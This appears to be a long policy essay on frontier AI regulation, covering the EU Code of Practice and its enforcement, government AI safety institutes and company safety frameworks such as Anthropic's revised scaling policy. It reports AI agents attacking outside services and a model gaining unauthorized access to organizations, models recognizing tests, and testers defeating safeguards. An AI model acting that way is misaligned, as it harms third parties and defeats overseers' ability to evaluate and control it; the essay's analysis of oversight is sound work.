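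This resembles SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, although the company sets its own thresholds, as in SB 53. But the AI Office can ask Halden to justify its thresholds, and the Commission can conclude that Halden has failed its Article 55 duty to mitigate systemic risk. No regulator in the three American states can overrule a company's judgment on that ground.

The chapter gives examples of safety mitigations, such as filtering the training data, training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, and giving a small group access first. These mitigations have to withstand attempts to get around them.

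The company must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and outsiders without state backing, and protect the model's weights against them. These requirements don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

A company must give the AI Office a report on the model by the day of release. In it, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment, and includes the results of its evaluations and any reports by outside testers. A company acting in good faith may submit an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The Code does not amount to licensing, because the AI Office does not approve the report. The company must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

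The public sees much less, because signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. SB 53 is stricter because it requires large developers to publish the framework itself, with redactions.

Serious incidents have their own reporting deadlines, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger them.

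| Event | First report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying out its own | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The five-day rule covers stolen weights even if nobody has been hurt, unlike the laws of California and New York.

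### From the first draft to the final text

The drafters published three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and took written comments on each. The final text was due by early May 2025 and came more than two months late.

The list of compulsory risks shrank from six in the first draft to four by the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The two risks dropped were the automation of AI research and large-scale discrimination. Discrimination moved to a list of risks that companies might consider, and civil society groups and members of the European Parliament protested. The final text partly addressed their objections by requiring companies to work through the five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights. Automated AI research appears only as one of the capabilities to take into account. Its absence from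 the compulsory list is worrying for the AI safety community, since the Carnegie report on SB 53 also named this danger.

The final text also weakened outside scrutiny somewhat. The March draft required independent assessment of a model's systemic risks, not just model evaluations, though it already exempted sufficiently safe models. The final text requires only that outsiders evaluate the model. So a biologist hired by Halden would test what the model can do, but would not have to judge whether Halden's safeguards and risk thresholds made sense as a whole.

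The March draft set an external security standard, the RAND Corporation's Security Level 3 or its equivalent, which describes protection against well-resourced criminal groups and insiders. In the final text, the company defines its own security goal. It must plan for much the same attackers, but an inspector can no longer hold it to an external standard.

Whistleblower protection was a separate commitment in the March draft. In the July version, it was one of several examples of good practice in a measure on "healthy risk culture." This change matters less than the similar cut in New York, because the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

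The drafters cut the number of safety and security commitments from 16 to ten, mostly by merging them. The Code still requires a framework and a report to the regulator, forbids developers to proceed when risks are unacceptable, and covers loss of control. Outside evaluation also remained the default, whereas California and New York dropped audits from their bills. The Code passes the content test more comfortably than SB 53. However, the exemptions could make the evaluation requirement meaningless if the AI Office accepts every claim that a model is similar to the last one.

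### Who signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first list of signatories on August 1, 2025. The Commission's later list has 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Several small firms, such as Accexible, have dropped off the list, but none of the large developers has. Most of the 21 do not build models with systemic risk, so the number of signatories is weak evidence about the safety chapter. The Commission describes that chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers.

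Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), companies that decline to sign do not get the legal certainty that signatories have, so xAI has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright another way. The company called the copyright part "clearly over-reach." Its choice suggests that industry found other parts of the Code harder to accept than the safety rules.

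Meta refused to sign any part of the code. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Act applies to all four companies if they offer general-purpose models in the EU.

### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code because it created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act." If he is right, the Commission has used a voluntary text to obtain rules that the European Parliament and the member states never adopted.

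The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code give their answer in a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute. They call the Code a voluntary tool and say that the safety chapter "specifies a way of complying" with one subset of the Act's obligations. A company that finds the Code too demanding can comply in another way.

Kaplan's complaint is weakest on the choice of risks, because the Act's preamble already mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves and "unintended issues of control." The Act also instructs the AI Office to encourage codes of practice that cover the assessment and management of systemic risks, so the drafters were not acting on their own initiative.

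Kaplan has a better case on outside evaluation. Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators, and the preamble's phrase "internal or independent external testing" seems to leave the choice open. The Code makes external testing the default. Its reporting rules also go further than the Act's. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, but doesn't list cybersecurity breaches. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting them.

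Meta's refusal shows that a company can decline these additions, but the Code still puts pressure on companies that don't sign, because the AI Office will naturally compare them with those that did. If Meta tested a very capable model only with its own staff, it would have to explain why that was enough when its competitors had hired outsiders. This pressure is one reason the AI safety community values the Code. Any general duty to "assess and mitigate" risk would have acquired some benchmark even without the Code, but a court might have had to supply it years later.

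### Attempts to delay the rules

The Code and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models faced serious opposition before they took effect. In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code. In early July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act that would cover those rules. The Commission refused and published the Code a week later, and Mistral then signed it.

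The next threat came from the Commission itself, which in November 2025 proposed a "digital omnibus," a package of amendments to simplify EU technology law. The part on AI became law in 2026. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report by the Chinese outlet Yicai, it delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems, which are used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, until December 2, 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products until August 2, 2028. The delay was a large concession to industry.

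The omnibus did not change the duties for models with systemic risk. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, confirmed that the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models would begin on August 2, 2026, as planned. Models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, as the Act had always allowed. The rules on frontier models thus survived a revision that postponed much of the rest of the Act. However, they apply to far fewer companies, and most European businesses had little reason to fight them.

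### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not fine anyone during the first year, and some companies took advantage of that. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an official said in March that larger providers had been hesitant to share information. OpenAI became more forthcoming as the end of that first year approached. In July it published an account of how its practices match the Code, summarized in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026).

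The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI took effect on August 2, 2026. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed loss of control among the risks that developers must address, and announced a confidential tool for whistleblowers and a Scientific Panel of 60 experts. The staff is small for the task. Five days before the powers took effect, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people.

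The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that these questions covered how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. The Code has separate provisions on each of these subjects. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

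By then OpenAI had reported its agents' attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office, although California's SB 53 did not require a report. The European rule worked better in this case, at least formally. But Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, Gao wrote.

Independent security researchers revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company had filed no formal incident report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit a security flaw. It also filed no report about a German-language website that its agents had turned into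 an improvised discussion forum.

Euractiv inferred that OpenAI reads "serious incident" narrowly, and noted that the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches makes the duty clearer, but that category also covers only "serious" breaches.

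The Commission's language hardened in September. On September 11, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "It is high time for these providers to get their house in order," as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. On October 9, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

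In *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews called this an investigation and asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), the Commission told Soares that the duties for a model last "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement." Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the Act is product legislation, built on ideas such as placing something on the market, and that unreleased models raise "complex interpretive questions."

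The Act's text partly supports each side. Article 55 mentions risks that stem from a model's development, which would make little sense if the Act did not apply before release. If a company later sells the model, the Commission can reasonably ask what happened during testing. If the company retires the model without releasing it, as it well might after a bad accident, the case for the exemption looks much stronger, and a recall would be pointless. The most dangerous models may be those that a developer uses only internally, and SB 53 covers internal use more clearly than the Act does.

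The Code partly gets around this problem. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators check whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept the commitments they signed, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident. The Code expressly covers development as well as release. But the Commission can't fine a company just for breaking the Code, so in court it would still need to show that the Act applied.

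In November the Commission asked both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That month three advocacy groups, joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, urged EU leaders to use every step of enforcement, up to fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, because the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

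The Code and the Act together pass the force test because the Commission can fine a developer far more than any American state can under its frontier safety law. But by early December 2026, the Commission had announced no fines or model restrictions over these incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported on December 6 in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that it was still assessing the two companies' replies. Bloomberg had reported that formal proceedings against both could open before the end of the month.

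## Government safety institutes and their international network

The EU's AI Office belongs to an international network of government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The AI Office can fine developers, but most other members are research organizations that test models with the developers' permission. The British and American members both date from November 2023. They are the most lasting product of 2023, the year the AI safety community's influence supposedly peaked, though both have since dropped "safety" from their names.

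### From Bletchley to San Francisco

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the EU that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Quartz reported that the summit also produced a deal to vet companies' models before release and an agreement to convene a global panel of experts, inspired by the UN's panel on climate change. The vetting was voluntary, so it only partly met the 2023 demand for mandatory testing.

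Britain already had a taskforce on frontier models with £100 million in initial funding, and Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration announced an American institute the same week and put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and does not regulate companies.

On May 21, 2024, at the next summit, in Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Companies also made promises there about safety frameworks. The governments' plan became a network at a meeting in San Francisco that November. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) lists the founding members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.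 The United States became the first chair.

The members agreed to research the risks of advanced AI, develop common testing methods, work toward shared interpretations of the results, and help countries with less technical capacity take part. They did not agree to inspect anyone, so the network is closer to a scientific association of governments than to the international agency with inspection powers that OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023.

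### The joint tests

The members ran three joint exercises in the network's first year. For the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's open models to see how differences in method affected the results.

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Testers translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two models in ten languages, including French, Kiswahili and Telugu. Some prompts asked for help with crimes or for private information, and others tried to get the model to break its rules. The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others. An AI model and human reviewers both graded the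 answers, and their grades did not always agree. A network can do this work better than a single institute, since few laboratories employ native speakers of both Kiswahili and Telugu.

The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. It covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity, according to the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, and that the network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. The main aim was to learn how to test agents, so the problems testers met mattered more than the scores.

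In a test for leaks, for example, a manager might ask an agent to email next week's work schedule to the team. The schedule is in a folder that also contains a doctor's note about an absent employee. If the agent attaches the whole folder, it completes the task but leaks medical information, even though nobody attacked it.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) reported that agents had trouble with ordinary cases of this type in the third exercise. They misjudged how sensitive the data was or who would read it, and sometimes they hallucinated. Automated and human graders could also disagree about the same performance, which is a practical problem for every institute because people cannot read the full record of thousands of tests. *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) describes how Singapore and South Korea then ran their own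 follow-up to test whether agents could complete multi-step tasks correctly and without leaks.

These exercises produced useful methods, but none tested for loss of control or for help with biological weapons, two of the dangers that had worried governments at Bletchley. The published lists of participants in the second and third exercises do not include the United States, which chaired the network at the time.

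### From "safety" to "action" and "impact"

France called the next summit, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit and widened its agenda to include jobs, the environment and AI in the public interest. About 60 countries signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The American refusal was in line with Vice President Vance's speech at the summit. The British government complained that the text said too little about national security and global governance.

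India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later, with "people, planet and progress" as its themes. Safety was now one of many subjects, and the meeting was largely about development and access to AI. The AI safety community clearly lost ground in relative terms, because the summits had been its most visible platform. But the summits could hardly have stayed limited to 28 governments and a narrow agenda once every large country wanted a share of the AI industry.

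The expert panel promised at Bletchley still focuses on AI safety. Led by Yoshua Bengio, it produced an interim report for Seoul, a full International AI Safety Report before Paris and a second edition in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations. The report summarizes evidence without recommending policies, which helps governments that disagree about regulation keep supporting it.

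It also finds that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and that models have become more likely to recognize when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass an institute's evaluation and still be dangerous. Developing better measurement methods is therefore part of safety work, which is relevant to interpreting the name changes.

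### New names, and what changed with them

| | UK institute | US institute | International network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original name | AI Safety Institute (2023) | AI Safety Institute (2023) | International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) |
| Later names | AI Security Institute (2025) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI (by November 2026) | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2025) |
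| Mandate | Kept weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control; added crime and dropped bias | Moved from AI safety broadly to national security, foreign models and help for industry | Moved from AI safety broadly to the science of testing |
| Staff | Grew to more than 100 technical staff | Still small; no permanent director in November 2026 | Supplied by members |
| Budget | £100 million at first; now shares larger sums with cyber defense | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024; bill to authorize funding in 2026 | Members fund their own work |
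| Access to models | Voluntary throughout; interrupted in September 2026 | Voluntary throughout; agreements with two companies in 2024 and five in 2026 | Through members |
| Published work | Continues | Had stopped by November 2026 | Continues |

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. It said the institute would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech and would set up a team on criminal uses of AI. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control remained on the agenda. Despite the new name, the mandate was now closer to the concerns of people who worry mainly about catastrophic harm.

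The institute's later work supports this reading. Its Frontier AI Trends Report, first published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks had risen from about 10% to about 50%. Testers got around the safeguards of every system they examined, although some newer safeguards took far longer to defeat. The institute would have had little reason to publish these findings if it had given up on safety to keep good relations with industry.

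The UK AI Security Institute's exact funding is hard to trace. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, but did not give the institute's share. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg has described the institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

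The American case is worse. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute CAISI in June 2025, he presented the change as a break with rules that had held innovators back. CAISI was to be industry's main contact in the government, test models for national security risks and assess foreign systems. Its role had narrowed, but it was still doing real evaluations that September, when it published a study that found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones.

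The US government's AI safety center deteriorated in 2026. Chris Fall resigned as director in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). By November the center had its third name, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). Another version of the story called the center a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

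That last change matters more than any of the names. Outside researchers cannot check an unpublished evaluation, and state regulators in California or New York cannot use it. Staff who report to the White House, even informally, may also find it harder to deliver results that embarrass a company the president favors. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without such a law, a commerce secretary can rename, redirect or shrink the center at will.

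The network removed "safety" from its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reported the change. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed it to a new focus on long-term priorities and announced that Britain would coordinate the network. The new name may also have made membership easier to defend in Washington, where "safety" had become a partisan word.

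The network's new name describes its work fairly well, since all three joint exercises were already about methods. Its members have since met in Seoul and issued a document on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The network mainly gave up a stated purpose. A group devoted to measurement can meet its goals by measuring well, even if no model becomes safer as a result.

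### CAISI's agreements with five companies

The American institute signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the center had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

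The agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release. Developers may also supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. If a tester asks an ordinary commercial model how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the model will probably refuse, and the tester learns only that the refusal training worked on that question. Testing a version without safeguards shows what information the model can provide, and therefore what a thief who copied its weights could get from it.

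xAI and Microsoft had no such arrangement with the US government in 2023, but they accepted one in 2026 under President Trump. MeriTalk quoted Fall, then newly appointed, as calling independent measurement "essential to understanding frontier AI and its national security implications." This is good evidence that testing before release no longer depends on one party's support. A June 2026 executive order on voluntary access to models is further evidence.

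CAISI's testing is weaker evidence about safety policy as the AI safety community understands it, because the administration values the tests for what they reveal about national security and can keep the results private. CAISI gained access to more companies' models and stopped publishing its findings in the same year.

### What the institutes cannot do

Suppose Halden, the imaginary developer, gives the British institute access to its new model three weeks before release. The testers find that the model can guide a biology student through producing a pathogen, and that they can get past its safeguards in two days. They tell Halden and brief ministers. Halden can fix the safeguards, postpone the launch or release the model on the planned date. The institute cannot block the release, fine Halden or require it to submit the model for testing, and if Halden dislikes the findings, it can decline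 to take part next time.

Voluntary testing still has some advantages. A company may be more willing to share an unfinished model with researchers who cannot punish it, and its engineers can fix a flaw within days, while a regulator might spend months in court to get access. But voluntary testing works best with developers that already want to know about their model's dangers.

The British institute's access to new models also depended on the goodwill of another government. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. An official told Politico, in a remark that Stan quoted, that this was "because they're American companies." Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and limited it to a set of American organizations. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold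 new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, although the institute had typically tested models before public release.

The request had no evident legal force in Britain, but the institute had no legal right it could invoke against it. The Trump administration reversed the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain therefore kept its access because of a decision made in Washington.

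By then the White House had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 and was dictating which companies and agencies could use the latest American models, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that it did not approve releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, saw a shift of power from the companies to the government. If CNBC's sources were right, the practice partly resembled the licensing that Altman proposed in 2023, but without a statute, published criteria or an independent agency. The testing center was not in charge, and the decisions concerned who should get a model rather than whether it was safe.

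British legislators have begun to doubt the voluntary approach too. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI to ask whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering "additional statutory requirements" (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In the same letter, she objected to Matt Clifford's plan to keep chairing a public research funder while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Clifford is a former AI adviser to the prime minister and helped to prepare the Bletchley summit.

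### The Manchester Compact

On November 29, 2026, the British institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026) quotes them as writing that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always acts as its developers intend. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. They considered this urgent because companies were already using AI to build AI. OpenAI had valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its human researchers, not counting shares.

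Burnham had the letter published the next day and told a parliamentary committee that AI might be approaching a point where it could improve itself without human direction. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact." The Prime Minister's Office listed four "guardrails" for it:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene
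- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- the public can trust that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first is the AI safety community's central concern, which a head of government stated as a goal for the world's largest economies. The second and third resemble duties that already exist in California, Illinois and the EU. None of the four is a pause, a license or a rule on liability, and the announcement specifies no consequences for countries or companies that ignore them.

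Burnham gave the institute a large role in the plan. It is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, evaluate models for companies that accept the offer, and share its expertise with other countries. No British prime minister had such a body to draw on before Bletchley. The letter also shows that an institute with "security" in its name can still publicly tell the government that nobody knows how to guarantee control of advanced AI.

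Agreement will be difficult. The Greek news site Enikos, relaying a Politico report, cited American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. The G20 usually works by consensus, so a text that satisfies both Washington and Beijing may well be as general as the Bletchley Declaration. Burnham's government intends to seek this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks take a long time, the institute that warned Burnham will still need companies' permission to test their next models.

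## Company safety frameworks

Testers at a government institute can report a danger, but the developer decides what to do about it. Most leading developers have a safety framework that describes how they will decide. California, New York and the EU now require these documents, but companies began writing them voluntarily in 2023. Several early frameworks included a promise to stop development under some conditions, and no American state law requires such a promise.

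### If-then commitments

Frameworks are built on *if-then commitments*. If a model reaches a stated dangerous capability, stated protections must be in place before the company goes further. The research nonprofit METR introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Anthropic became the first company to try it that September, with its Responsible Scaling Policy.

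*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes what a complete commitment would contain. The company first decides how much risk it will accept, then chooses a measurable sign that a model has become dangerous and a measurable standard for the protections. Once tests show the sign, the company has to meet the standard. If it can't, it pauses development or deployment until it can.

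If-then commitments partly answer Anton Leicht's objection that safety rules impose burdens now for benefits that may come later. Most of the burden arises only when a model turns out to be dangerous, so people who disagree about when that will happen can sign the same text. This also meant that companies gave up little in 2023 by promising to pause, because no model was close to the thresholds.

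### From a biology test to a release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, participants in an experiment drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet, according to the model's system card, the safety report published with it. This did not prove that the model had crossed the threshold for requiring the protections Anthropic called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). But Anthropic could not rule that out, as it had done for earlier models, so it released the model with those protections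 as a precaution.

The most important ASL-3 protection is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content and block it. Trusted users, such as vetted scientists, can get exemptions. Anthropic also restricts access to the model's weights and pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers. By October 2026 it had built an automated system to attack its biological weapons classifiers and had compared the results with what outsiders found between April and September. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal almost three months early.

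The 2025 decision is a fair example of the method working, except that Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on May 14, eight days before the release. The earlier version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, while the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision in its list of changes, and perhaps it was. But a company is unlikely to be found in breach of a standard if it can redefine that standard shortly before having to meet it.

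The higher threshold covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model to replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world whose skills it would otherwise need to develop such a weapon. For this threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt protections that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to defeat, probably including security near the RAND Corporation's Level 4. Anthropic's own plan promises less than the company says safety would require across the industry. It commits only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use.

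### How the idea spread

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It limited both deployment and development based on a model's risk level and set up a Safety Advisory Group, as summarized in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Google DeepMind published its own framework on May 17, 2024.

Four days later, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to set its own thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, which was a conditional version of the pause demanded in 2023.

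By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks. METR found that nine of the twelve included conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which examined nine leading developers in July, found published frameworks at five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had none. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) had both signed the Seoul commitments but missed the deadline to publish by more than a year without penalty, so the commitments fail the force test.

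### What the companies rewrote

The table compares each company's first framework with its latest published version.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | September 2023 | December 2023 | May 2024 |
| Latest version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Original rule on stopping | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | Release nothing above "medium" risk; stop developing anything above "high" | Hold deployment or development, or take other precautions, if safeguards are not ready |
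| Rule now | No promise to pause alone; company stays free to do so | Release "high" models once safeguards are sufficient; "critical" models also need safeguards during development | No firm promise to pause |
| If a rival goes ahead | Stricter commitments apply only if rivals match them | Company may relax its requirements, under conditions | Use of the framework may depend on what others do |
| Main additions | Regular risk reports, public goals, outside review | AI self-improvement as a tracked danger | Manipulation, misalignment and internal use |

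Anthropic's revision attracted the most attention because Anthropic had made the clearest promise. PC Gamer quotes the 2023 text, which said that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the February 2026 version the most significant update yet. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says of the second list, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

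Anthropic says it withdrew the promise because of a collective action problem. If a careful company pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. The argument is serious, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen," so it withdrew the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

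Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Karnofsky also accepted that readers had easily got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause even if others did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that changing an unconditional policy to a conditional one is "of course massive," and that the company could have written the condition into the text from the start.

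The critic is right about the text, since reserving the right to amend a promise is different from making one that lapses when competitors misbehave. Karnofsky is right that outsiders should not have treated the policy as irrevocable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. Calling them all worthless goes too far, because Anthropic did follow the policy in 2025 when doing so was a burden. But it is now hard to rely on the promise in any framework that is hardest for the company to keep.

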